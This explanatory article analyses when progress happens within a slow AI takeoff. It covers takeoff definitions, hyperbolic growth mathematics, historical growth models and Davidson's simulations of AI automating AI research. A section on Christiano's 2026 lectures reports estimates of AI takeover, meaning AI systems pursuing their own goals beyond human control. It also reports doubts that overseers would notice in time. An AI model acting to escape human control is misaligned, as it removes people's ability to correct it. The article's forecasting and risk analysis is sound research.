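# How progress is distributed over the course of a slow AI takeoff

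## What a slow takeoff is and how to say when its progress happens

An AI takeoff is the transition in which artificial intelligence goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. This definition follows *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a short study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-run future of AI. Much of the debate about takeoffs has been about how long they would last. A fast takeoff would last days or weeks, and a slow one would last years or decades.

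The length of a takeoff doesn't determine when the change happens within those years or decades. A thirty-year takeoff could bring a thirtieth of the change each year, or little could seem to happen for twenty-five years and nearly everything in the last five. A government that expected even change but got late change would use up most of its time to prepare before it saw much to prepare for. People who say that "most of the change comes late" may also mean quite different things, because they date the start of the takeoff differently and measure different quantities.

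### Two meanings of "slow"

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a forum post that collects competing definitions, he measures from when a machine is roughly as intelligent as a human to when it reaches strong superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond that of all present-day humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, lists two milestones in between: "crossover", after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and the point where a single system is as capable as all of human civilization.

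Later writers also define takeoff speed by calendar time, but they use different thresholds. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord also start from near-human-level AI, but they add an alternative endpoint, when AI does almost all economically productive work, and they call a takeoff slow if it lasts years. The LessWrong wiki entry *AI Takeoff* also counts years as slow. A six-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but slow by theirs. The shorter usage is now common. For example, Ajeya Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes a "slow" takeoff in which the world goes from automated science to something out of science fiction within a matter of years.

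The other meaning of "slow" comes from economics. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over "a complete 4 year interval" before "the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. If a one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it, the takeoff is fast. World output might also never double within a year, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls "no takeoff".

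To double in four years, output has to grow by about 19% a year. World growth has recently been near 3%, so even Christiano's slow takeoff means the world economy growing far faster than it has in living memory.

AI Impacts checked whether world output had ever broken Christiano's pattern and found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The period from 10,000 to 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, is probably the other case, though the records are very sparse. In the better-documented history since these two periods, a moderately fast doubling has come before each faster one.

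Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* restates the test as a ratio of each doubling time to the next. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2, with each doubling taking about half as long as the one before. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3. Every doubling since has had a ratio below 2, and at one point the doubling time lengthened from 15 years to 23.

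A takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, AI output triples every year, and human output stays at 1. Around the time AI output matches human output, total output in successive years is 1.01, 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2 and 4. The step from 2 to 4 is the first doubling within a year. Over the previous four years, total output rose from 1.01 to 2, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make that a complete doubling. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's standard, although annual growth went from about 2% to 100% in five years.

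### Start, finish and yardstick

The takeoff window is the time between a stated starting point and a stated end point. Davidson's report calls both choices arbitrary, and his forecasts depend on them. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of his model, he starts the window when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and ends it at 100%. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100, he gives about even odds that this takes less than three years. When he applies the same two percentages to AI research and development alone, the chance of a takeoff under three years drops to about 30%.

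He expects the same future in both forecasts. He thinks AI will automate AI research before it automates the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it could do more than 20% of the research, so the economy's window would start later, when progress is already faster.

The choice of what to measure can matter even more. Capability (what AI systems can do), research speed (how fast AI research advances compared with some earlier pace) and economic output need not move together. Davidson separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact and describes how either could be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns could keep very capable systems out of most of the economy and ease only over decades. Or firms might adopt each new generation of AI with less delay than the last, so that the impact arrives over a shorter period than the capabilities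 did. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. In their example, a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

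Cotra gives the example of the classic fast-takeoff story, in which AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while batteries, materials and spacecraft barely improve. Centuries' worth of physical technology then arrives in months, weeks or days. She notes that a graph of physical technology in this story would stay almost flat until very late, while a graph of the AI systems' cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029.

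Research speed is a rate, whereas capability and output are levels. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers a case in which AI makes AI research run ten times faster and the factor stays at ten. Research speed then stops changing, but capability keeps rising, with each year bringing as much progress as a decade did before. World output has the advantage of long historical records, though critics object that it may lag well behind the capabilities that matter.

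### Kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as in 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, so its doubling time is constant. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, a quantity that starts at 100 grows to 110, then 132, 172, 240 and 360.

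Hyperbolic growth is a kind of superexponential growth that follows a power law and would reach infinity at a finite date if the formula held throughout. For example, dividing 60 by 6, then by 5, by 4 and so on gives the series 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60, and the next step would be a division by zero. Such a series can lag far behind an exponential one for most of its course, then suddenly overtake it.

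One equation covers most of these cases. Let A be the quantity that grows, k a constant and p the growth exponent:

rate of change of A = k × A^p

Growth is linear when p is 0, faster than linear but slower than exponential when p is between 0 and 1, exponential when p is 1, and hyperbolic when p is above 1. In the series 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60, p is 2. Whenever A doubles, its rate of change quadruples, so the next doubling takes half as long.

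The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a takeoff of this type in 1985. In Ord's retelling, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes half a year, and by the end of year four the speed is infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The claim is only that a hyperbola might fit a large part of the growth before growth departs from that curve. He also shows that shrinking doubling times do not prove growth is hyperbolic. If a quantity grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, its growth speeds up forever, yet the quantity is finite on every date.

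### Five doublings in 31 years

This example uses Christiano's ratio of 2. World output starts at 1 and doubles five times, with the doublings taking 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, so it reaches 32 after 31 years. The first doubling time is close to the last entry in Davidson's historical table, which is 19 years. The table below assumes steady growth within each doubling.

| Year | World output | Doublings done (of 5) | Share of the absolute gain |
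|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 15.5 | 1.96 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 24 | 4 | 2 | 10% |
| 26 | 5.66 | 2.5 | 15% |
| 28 | 8 | 3 | 23% |
| 30 | 16 | 4 | 48% |
| 30.04 | 16.5 | 4.04 | 50% |
| 31 | 32 | 5 | 100% |

At year 15.5, halfway through the period, world output has not quite doubled, and about 3% of the absolute gain has occurred. Half the doublings are complete at year 26. Half the absolute gain is complete about two weeks after year 30, so the final year adds more to output than the previous thirty combined.

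This path passes Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling ends at year 28 and the one-year doubling begins at year 30. It also lasts for decades if the window is the full 31 years, but other windows are just as defensible. Davidson likes to measure from when annual growth reaches 5% to when it reaches 20%. Here growth jumps past 5% at year 16 and past 20% at year 28, so by his measure the takeoff lasts twelve years.

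The midpoint also depends on the chosen end point. Adding one more doubling, which takes half a year, moves the midpoint of the absolute gain from just after year 30 to just after year 31. In any run of doublings, the last one adds slightly more than all the earlier ones combined, so the midpoint in absolute units always falls in the final doubling.

Output follows a roughly hyperbolic path. At the end of each doubling, it equals 32 divided by (32 − t), where t is the year. This formula goes to infinity in year 32, one year after the window ends.

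### The same progress on different scales

A steady exponential that also rises from 1 to 32 in 31 years doubles five times, once every 6.2 years. The last doubling brings 52% of the gain in absolute units, so steady exponential growth is back-loaded by that measure (most of the change falls in the last part of the window). Measured in doublings, the same growth is even, because each stretch of 6.2 years brings 20% of the total.

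The 16-8-4-2-1 path is back-loaded in both absolute units and doublings, with half its doublings falling in the last five of 31 years. Any quantity that has grown at a steady rate for long enough is back-loaded in absolute units, so saying this of AI tells readers very little. Back-loading in doublings is a much stronger property because it requires the growth rate to rise.

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes Tobias Baumann's suggestion that "time" in a takeoff could mean economic time, which adjusts for the rate of economic growth. If each unit of economic time is one doubling of world output, the 16-8-4-2-1 path advances evenly by definition.

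Computer chess is a real example of the trouble with scales in AI. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, followed chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ratings rose by an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, reaching a superhuman 3547. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) calls the slope "strikingly linear" for an earlier set of engines, which rose from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011. On this scale, progress was even, and half of it was complete by 1988.

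But an Elo rating is a logarithm. As Ord explains, the more basic quantity is a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Under the usual Elo formula, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a gain of 37.6 points a year multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.24 and doubles them roughly every 3.2 years. Measured in odds, more than half of the progress over the sixty-two years came after 2015.

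A third scale gives a third answer. Take the score, between 0% and 100%, that a program could expect against an opponent rated 2882, Magnus Carlsen's record and the highest rating any human has reached. That score climbs from 9% to 91% while the program gains 800 points, which takes about 21 years at the average pace. Before and after, it hardly moves. So the same engines improved steadily, or explosively, or in an S-curve that has long since flattened out. (The ratings come from games against people up to 2006 and from games between machines afterwards, so the arithmetic is a better guide to the scales than to the exact history of chess.)

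Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with about 242 more Elo points, so the straight line rested on exponential growth in computing. The programs needed this growth because each extra move of look-ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* estimates that one extra move adds about 200 points.

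Chess has a formula for converting one scale into another, but Ord points out that there is no agreed way to put numbers on AI capability in general, even where people agree on which system is better. Suppose, for example, that a system's error rate falls from one in 100 tasks to one in 1,000, and then to one in 10,000. The number of tasks per error grows tenfold each time, but accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%, so the second gain in accuracy is a tenth of the first.

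Some properties do stay the same when the scale changes. If a quantity goes to infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does too, on the same date. Superexponential growth depends more on the scale, and Ord notes that a quantity can grow superexponentially while its logarithm does not. The share of progress that falls late in a window depends on the scale even more, as the chess record shows, so the claim that "most change comes late" is meaningless without a stated measure.

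There are currently four views of a slow takeoff, and they mostly concern different measures of progress. Christiano expects world output to double in ever shorter periods, which would put most of the growth near the end, after weaker AI has already transformed much of the economy. Ord finds it plausible that AI capability will grow faster as AI takes over AI research, continue growing at a fast but steady rate for a while, and then level off. Others compare AI with electricity and expect the economic change to be spread over decades. According to Sarma and colleagues, electricity's productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after its first adoption. A fourth group expects research inside AI companies to speed up years before much of the effect appears in economic output.

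## The view that most of the change comes near the end

In February 2018 Paul Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, an essay that argued against the picture of AI progress then common among AI safety researchers. They imagined powerful AI arriving in a world much like that of 2018, with one project about to gain the means to overpower everyone else. In a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement was about the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He expected weaker AI to transform the world first, so that AGI would arrive when "everything is already going crazy".

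### Weaker AI first

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that a worse version of a thing is easier to build, so people usually build it earlier. The second is that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as AGI itself. If both are true, the effects of AI can't all arrive with the best system, because people will already have put a slightly worse one to work, and an even worse one before that. Growth then has to pass through intermediate rates. In the fast takeoff that Christiano was arguing against, growth goes "from 3%/year to 3000%/year without stopping at 30%/year".

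Christiano thinks this reasoning has a very good record with past technologies. The biggest exception is nuclear weapons, because a lump of uranium slightly too small for a chain reaction cannot produce a nuclear explosion at all. But physics gave people strong reasons to expect that jump, and he had not found similarly strong reasons to expect one in AI.

Of the arguments for a jump, Christiano takes the comparison between humans and chimpanzees most seriously. The two species have similar brains, yet groups of humans radically outcompete groups of chimpanzees. If a slightly worse AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the takeoff would probably be fast. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. It favors whatever helps an individual animal leave offspring, and the human capacity for science was close to a fluke. A trait that isn't being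 selected for can leap while the selected trait improves in small steps. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects it to improve in small steps.

He answers several other arguments by pointing to the next-best system. An AGI might improve itself, but a worse one would already be improving itself more slowly. Training a much bigger model might produce a leap, but someone will have trained a smaller one first. If AGI would spread through the economy much faster than earlier software did, a worse AGI would spread at some speed in between.

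These replies make it very likely that a weaker predecessor will exist, but they don't establish how long before AGI it will appear or how much it will do in the meantime. In an exchange with Christiano published in 2021, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that there would be predecessors but denied that they must have a comparable impact. A predecessor that arrives two weeks before AGI would satisfy the first premise but leave the world no time to change. Christiano expected a gap of years, but that expectation also depends on how fast developers improve their systems and how fast everyone else adopts them.

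Christiano calls this takeoff "slow" because of what happens before the end. If two people agree on the date of superintelligence, the one who expects a slow takeoff expects AI to have a large effect on the world sooner, because the intermediate systems matter more. The end is still very fast. Christiano warned that the whole process would take only a few years, so governments and researchers could easily fail to use the warning they got. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the 2021 debate, reports that he still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff.

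### The dispute over the name

A "slow" takeoff may therefore reach a given level of AI earlier than a "fast" one. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the name for this reason, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. Its author had long assumed that a "slow" takeoff would take more calendar time, but weakly expects it to take less, because people would use AI to help build better AI throughout a smooth takeoff and only near the end of a sharp one.

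Some people defend the old name, "slow". Someone who drives from Los Angeles to New York on Monday may arrive before someone who flies on Friday, but the flight is still faster. "Smooth" can also mislead, since a smooth takeoff can be short. Suppose the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33 computing operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10^34. Developers might cross that gap in a year by using more computers, with no jump along the way. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with Mount Everest, which is dangerous to ski down even though each spot is barely higher or lower than the spot a millimeter away.

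### The mathematics of a late finish

Christiano's test, a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling, doesn't settle how much of the change a slow takeoff could leave until the end. Hyperbolic growth gives a way to work it out, starting from the growth equation with p above 1:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating gives

A^(−(p−1)) = (p − 1) × k × (t* − t)

where t* is the date on which A would become infinite. Solving for A gives

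A = [(p − 1) × k × (t* − t)]^(−1/(p−1))

so A grows as (t* − t) to the power −1/(p−1).

The second equation implies that the time left until t* is proportional to A^(−(p−1)), so each doubling of A multiplies the time left by 2^(−(p−1)). Each doubling therefore uses up the same fraction of the remaining time, and takes 2^(−(p−1)) times as long as the one before.

With p = 2, A grows as 1/(t* − t), and each doubling takes half as long as the last. With p = 1.5, A grows as 1/(t* − t)², and each doubling takes about 71% as long. A one-year doubling directly follows a doubling that took 2^(p−1) years, which is four years when p is 3. Hyperbolic growth therefore passes Christiano's test only if p is 3 or less.

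The share of progress that falls late depends on p and on where the window ends. The window has to end before t*, because a window that reached t* would contain infinitely many doublings. The table covers the last tenth, about three years and one month, of a 31-year window in which A rises from 1 to 32. In the final column, the window is still 31 years long, but A doubles ten times, to 1,024.

| Growth exponent p | Lengths of the five doublings (years) | Share of the five doublings in the last tenth | Share of the absolute gain in the last tenth | Share of the doublings in the last tenth, if there are ten |
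|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 6.2 each | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 11.0, 7.8, 5.5, 3.9, 2.8 | 22% | 55% | 41% |
| 2 | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 41% | 78% | 67% |

At p = 1.5, growth accelerates much less toward the end. After 31 years, A still takes 2.8 years to double. The next three doublings take another 4.3 years, and only the third takes less than a year. Over five doublings, 22% of the doublings fall in the last tenth of the time, which is noticeably more than an even share, but most of the progress comes earlier. Most of the doublings come near the end only if the exponent is high or growth continues through very many doublings. A real quantity would run into limits before t*, and the earlier those limits end the hyperbolic growth, the less of the progress comes late.

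### What the historical record supports

The case for expecting such a curve comes mostly from history. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola in *Science* to estimates of world population over about two thousand years. In their fit, population grew as (t* − t) to the power −0.99, which makes p about 2.01. They put t* at Friday, 13 November 2026.

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Following Thomas Malthus, he assumed that better technology raises food production and that population then grows until people are back at subsistence, so the size of the population tracks the level of technology. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people improve technology at twice the rate.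 Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which is p = 2.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 people, to 1990. He compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start. For most of the record, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population. He also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in much besides size, but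 this test doesn't depend on exact population figures for the distant past.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, models output instead of population, using a series of gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. Earlier fits had drawn a single smooth curve, but Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation so that he could estimate a range of possible paths and check how surprising each new data point was. In his best fit, the exponent p is about 1.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. He took this result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could collapse as well as explode, not as a forecast of infinite output. With this exponent, 24% of the doublings in a five-doubling window come in its last tenth, which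 is much closer to the gentle row of the table than to the steep one.

Robin Hanson, another economist, interpreted the same kind of data as a series of steps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted a combination of exponentials to about two million years of estimated world product. He found that growth was steady within each of three eras (hunting, farming and industry) and roughly a hundred times faster in each era than in the last. In his later summaries, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 under farming and every 15 under industry. He concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" another era within the next century, with output doubling in days.

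Hanson's reading also puts most of the change late, but it doesn't support Christiano's intermediate stage. Suppose an economy that doubles every 15 years contains a new sector that doubles every month. The sector grows from a hundredth of the old economy's size to the same size in under seven months. No four-year doubling has time to finish first, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. The change from farming to industry was more gradual, which Hanson attributed to industry complementing farming, whereas farming had replaced hunting. The next transition would therefore depend heavily on whether AI complements the rest of the economy or replaces it.

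AI Impacts searched for precedents in Wikipedia's estimates of gross world product, most of which come from the economist Bradford DeLong. For each date, it worked out how long output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. It found no such doubling in two cases, and the one at the beginning of farming required some extrapolation. Output doubled in the 6,000 years before 4000 BC, so the question was whether it had ever doubled within 24,000 years before that. Near the end of the earlier period, output was taking 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. At that pace, a doubling, which required growth of $1.8 billion, would have taken 45,000 years.

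The next doubling took only a sixth as long. A hyperbola would need a p of about 3.6 to produce that ratio, far above Kremer's and Roodman's estimates. A jump between eras fits these two cases better. An episode in the Middle Ages nearly made the list, because output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. It is excluded only because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output shrank between 1100 and 1300, so the doubling after 1300 was partly a recovery.

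### Weak early data and the missing acceleration

All four studies depend on figures for the distant past that are closer to guesses than measurements, since nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, let alone its output. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the evidence before modern times is too poor to show a smooth acceleration, and that steady slow growth broken by a few great transitions could fit it just as well. AI Impacts' two precedents come from the least reliable part of the record, and according to a note on the group's page, its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong.

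Population growth clearly rose overall, even though the data are poor. Kremer's figures put the population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500, which is average growth of about 0.04% a year. If the first figure is three times too high or too low, the average is still between 0.03% and 0.05%. In the 1960s, population grew by about 2% a year. But errors of this size could easily make it impossible to tell whether growth rose along a curve or in steps, and the timing of a takeoff depends on which it was.

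The other objection is that growth has slowed in the period with the best data. World output grew by about 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and has grown more slowly since. Population growth peaked in the 1960s. When von Foerster's date arrived last month, about 8.3 billion people were alive and their number was growing by less than 1% a year. Output in recent decades has also repeatedly been below the middle of the range that Roodman's model implied.

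Kremer explained the slowdown by arguing that once people become rich enough, they have fewer children as their incomes rise, so extra output stops producing extra inventors. Tom Davidson extended this argument to AI in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). If AI can do research, extra output can buy computer chips to run more AI researchers, and the old feedback resumes without anyone having more children. Kremer's explanation is reasonable, but it means that the past suggests faster growth from AI only if AI is a good enough inventor. Simulations of automated research try to answer more directly whether it will be.

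Hanson expects steady growth within an era, so the decades since 1950 somewhat favor his steps over a smooth hyperbola. Anyone who sides with Hanson on this evidence should be less confident that a four-year doubling will come before a one-year doubling.

### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave three public lectures in Toronto on 9, 10 and 11 November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened the first by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He uses "takeover", as distinct from "takeoff", to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He puts the chance of this within three years at about even if AI development continues as fast as possible. The second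 lecture examined how AI could accelerate its own development, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026).

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), which appeared the following week, Christiano said there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of a takeover in that time nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers race ahead without taking precautions that would slow them much. He wants AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

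Christiano's main short-term worry is the automation of AI research. As AI does more of AI development, the amount and quality of that work could rise very quickly. He sees "very little chance" of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Shortly before he spoke, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

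Christiano's dates have changed more than the rest of his account. He still expects AI that falls short of superintelligence to do important work first and to help build its successors. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. But in 2018 Christiano expected these intermediate systems to transform the whole economy, giving everyone a few years of unmistakable warning. In 2026 he worries about intermediate systems that are speeding up research inside AI companies, and he doubts that the people who assess risks there would notice in time if things went wrong.

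World output is still growing at about 3% a year. Suppose superintelligence arrived within a year and the first one-year doubling of world output began at the end of 2028. To pass Christiano's 2018 test for a slow takeoff, output would have to double between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028. Nearly two of those four years have passed with 3% growth, so output would need to grow by about 37% in each of the next two. Without that growth, the future to which Christiano gives a one-in-three chance would be a fast takeoff by his own definition, unless the economy took several more years to respond to superintelligence.

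Other people who expect rapid progress are more cautious about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 not far below one half. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome. He notes that small differences in how fast an exponential speeds up can dramatically change when things happen.

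## Simulations in which AI gradually takes over AI research

The historical record doesn't show whether AI will be a good enough inventor to make growth accelerate again. Several forecasters have tried to settle this with simulations in which AI takes over AI research a few tasks at a time. The best-known early one is the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson built at Open Philanthropy and published in 2023. Later models use other milestones and give much earlier dates, but they keep the same loop, in which AI does more of the research, so it improves faster and can soon do still more.

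### From automated tasks to faster progress

Davidson's model tracks effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same number of operations gives twice as much effective compute. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, the effective compute of the largest training run is the efficiency of the algorithms times the number of operations a dollar buys times the dollars spent.

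The simulation runs in short time steps. At each step, the effective compute of the largest training run so far determines what share of tasks AI can do. AI takes over those tasks in research on algorithms and chips, and people concentrate on the rest. More research gets done, so algorithms and chips improve faster. The next training run then has more effective compute than it would otherwise have had, and AI can take over more tasks.

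A second loop runs alongside this one. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of an AI system, which makes more AI workers available for each task that AI has already taken over. Both loops also operate through better chips, but more slowly, because factories have to make new chips before anyone can use them, while a better algorithm can run on existing chips at once.

The simplest version in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* combines people and AI in one formula:

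research effort = L^(1−f) × C^f

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. When f is 0, only people matter, and when f is 1, only AI does. In between, the growth rate of research effort is a weighted average of the two growth rates:

growth of effort = (1 − f) × growth of L + f × growth of C

Suppose L grows by 25% a year and C by 100%. Research effort then grows by 25% a year if no tasks are automated, 44% if a quarter are, 63% if half are and 100% if all are. AI starts to matter more than hiring when around a quarter of tasks are automated, or perhaps 35% once Davidson allows for bottlenecks. Before that, most of the acceleration comes from people spending more money.

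The last step turns research effort into better algorithms. In Davidson's central estimate, which is one of the most disputed numbers in the model, each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If effort grows by 25% a year, efficiency doubles every 2.2 years. If effort grew by 63% a year for long enough that cumulative effort grew at the same rate, efficiency would double about every 11 months. But C includes algorithmic efficiency, so it would then grow faster too, creating a feedback loop.

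### Davidson's three years

Davidson's window runs from when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could do 100%, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task only if firms could profitably hand it over within a year of making this a priority, and if there were enough chips to replace everyone who does it.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a best guess that AI at the end of the window needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI at the start, though it also considers ten times and 100 million times plausible. It gives reasons for both ends of this range. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and an AI model three times as large takes only about ten times as much computation to train. Jobs are also hard to split because their tasks depend on each other. Firms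 usually take decades to reorganize work around a machine that does a fifth of it, so if AI improves quickly, they may get little from partial automation until full automation is close.

The main reason to expect a wide gap is that AI is much better at some tasks than others. Davidson suggests that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive work that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that are far from able to do the rest. AI could likewise do a fifth of today's work long before it could do all of it. The comparison with brains does not account for this, because it places every mind on a single scale of intelligence.

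With best-guess inputs, the simulation takes about 12 years to cross the gap without help from AI, and about five with AI doing research. When Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, the median was 2.9 years. This is lower than the best-guess result of five years partly because the median gap in these runs was about 2,000-fold, and partly because the automation of AI research had a head start over the rest of the economy in some runs. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5.

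Takeoff lasts about as long when measured between other start and end points. *Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page for these runs, gives a median of 2.4 years for annual world growth to rise from 5% to 20%. The combined cognitive output of people and AI takes 2.1 years to rise from two to ten times what people would produce alone.

The pace changes greatly within these few years. The table gives median doubling times, in years, at four dates before AI can do every cognitive task.

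| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Computation per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Algorithms improve only slightly faster five years before the end than ten years before. The pace of improvement doubles over the next three years, then rises sixfold in the year after that. Davidson thinks world output grows too fast in the simulations, because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it.

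A rough calculation of how the window divides between the earlier and later tasks assumes that tasks become automatable at even intervals across the gap. It also assumes that progress runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast as it would without AI, where f is the share of tasks AI can do, because people move to the tasks it can't do yet. The speedup is 1.25 when f is 20% and 1.67 when f is 40%, close to Davidson's guesses of about 1.3 and 1.8 for AI research. Under these assumptions, the time needed to cross any small slice of the gap is proportional to 1 − f. Adding up the slices gives relative times of 0.195 between 20% and 50%, and 0.125 between 50% and 100%.

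Going from 20% to 50% of tasks, the first three-eighths of the gap, therefore takes 61% of the window. In a five-year takeoff, that is about three years, and going from 50% to 100% takes the other two. Going from 80% to 100% takes less than four months. This calculation is much cruder than the simulation, but in it AI's help shortens the crossing by a factor of 2.5, the same factor Davidson reports.

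Progress is steepest at the end mostly because of the number of AI workers. Training an advanced system takes far more computation than running one copy. In one of Davidson's examples, a developer spends four months training the first AI able to do every cognitive task, then uses a tenth of the same chips to run 100 million copies for research, each as productive as a human researcher. He assumes that doubling the efficiency of algorithms takes 40,000 researcher-years today and would take four million by then, because the easier discoveries would already have been made. The copies could supply four million researcher-years in about two weeks, though Davidson estimates that the doubling would take about a month, and waiting for experiments could make it slower.

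His window ends just as this begins, and he expects superintelligence within another year. Progress would therefore be more back-loaded in a window that ran to superintelligence than in his.

### From AI 2027 to the November forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). In a supplement, the takeoff forecast, the forecasters worked out the timing of each step by guessing how long people would need without AI's help, then dividing by a pace multiplier, which is how many times faster progress would be with AI's help.

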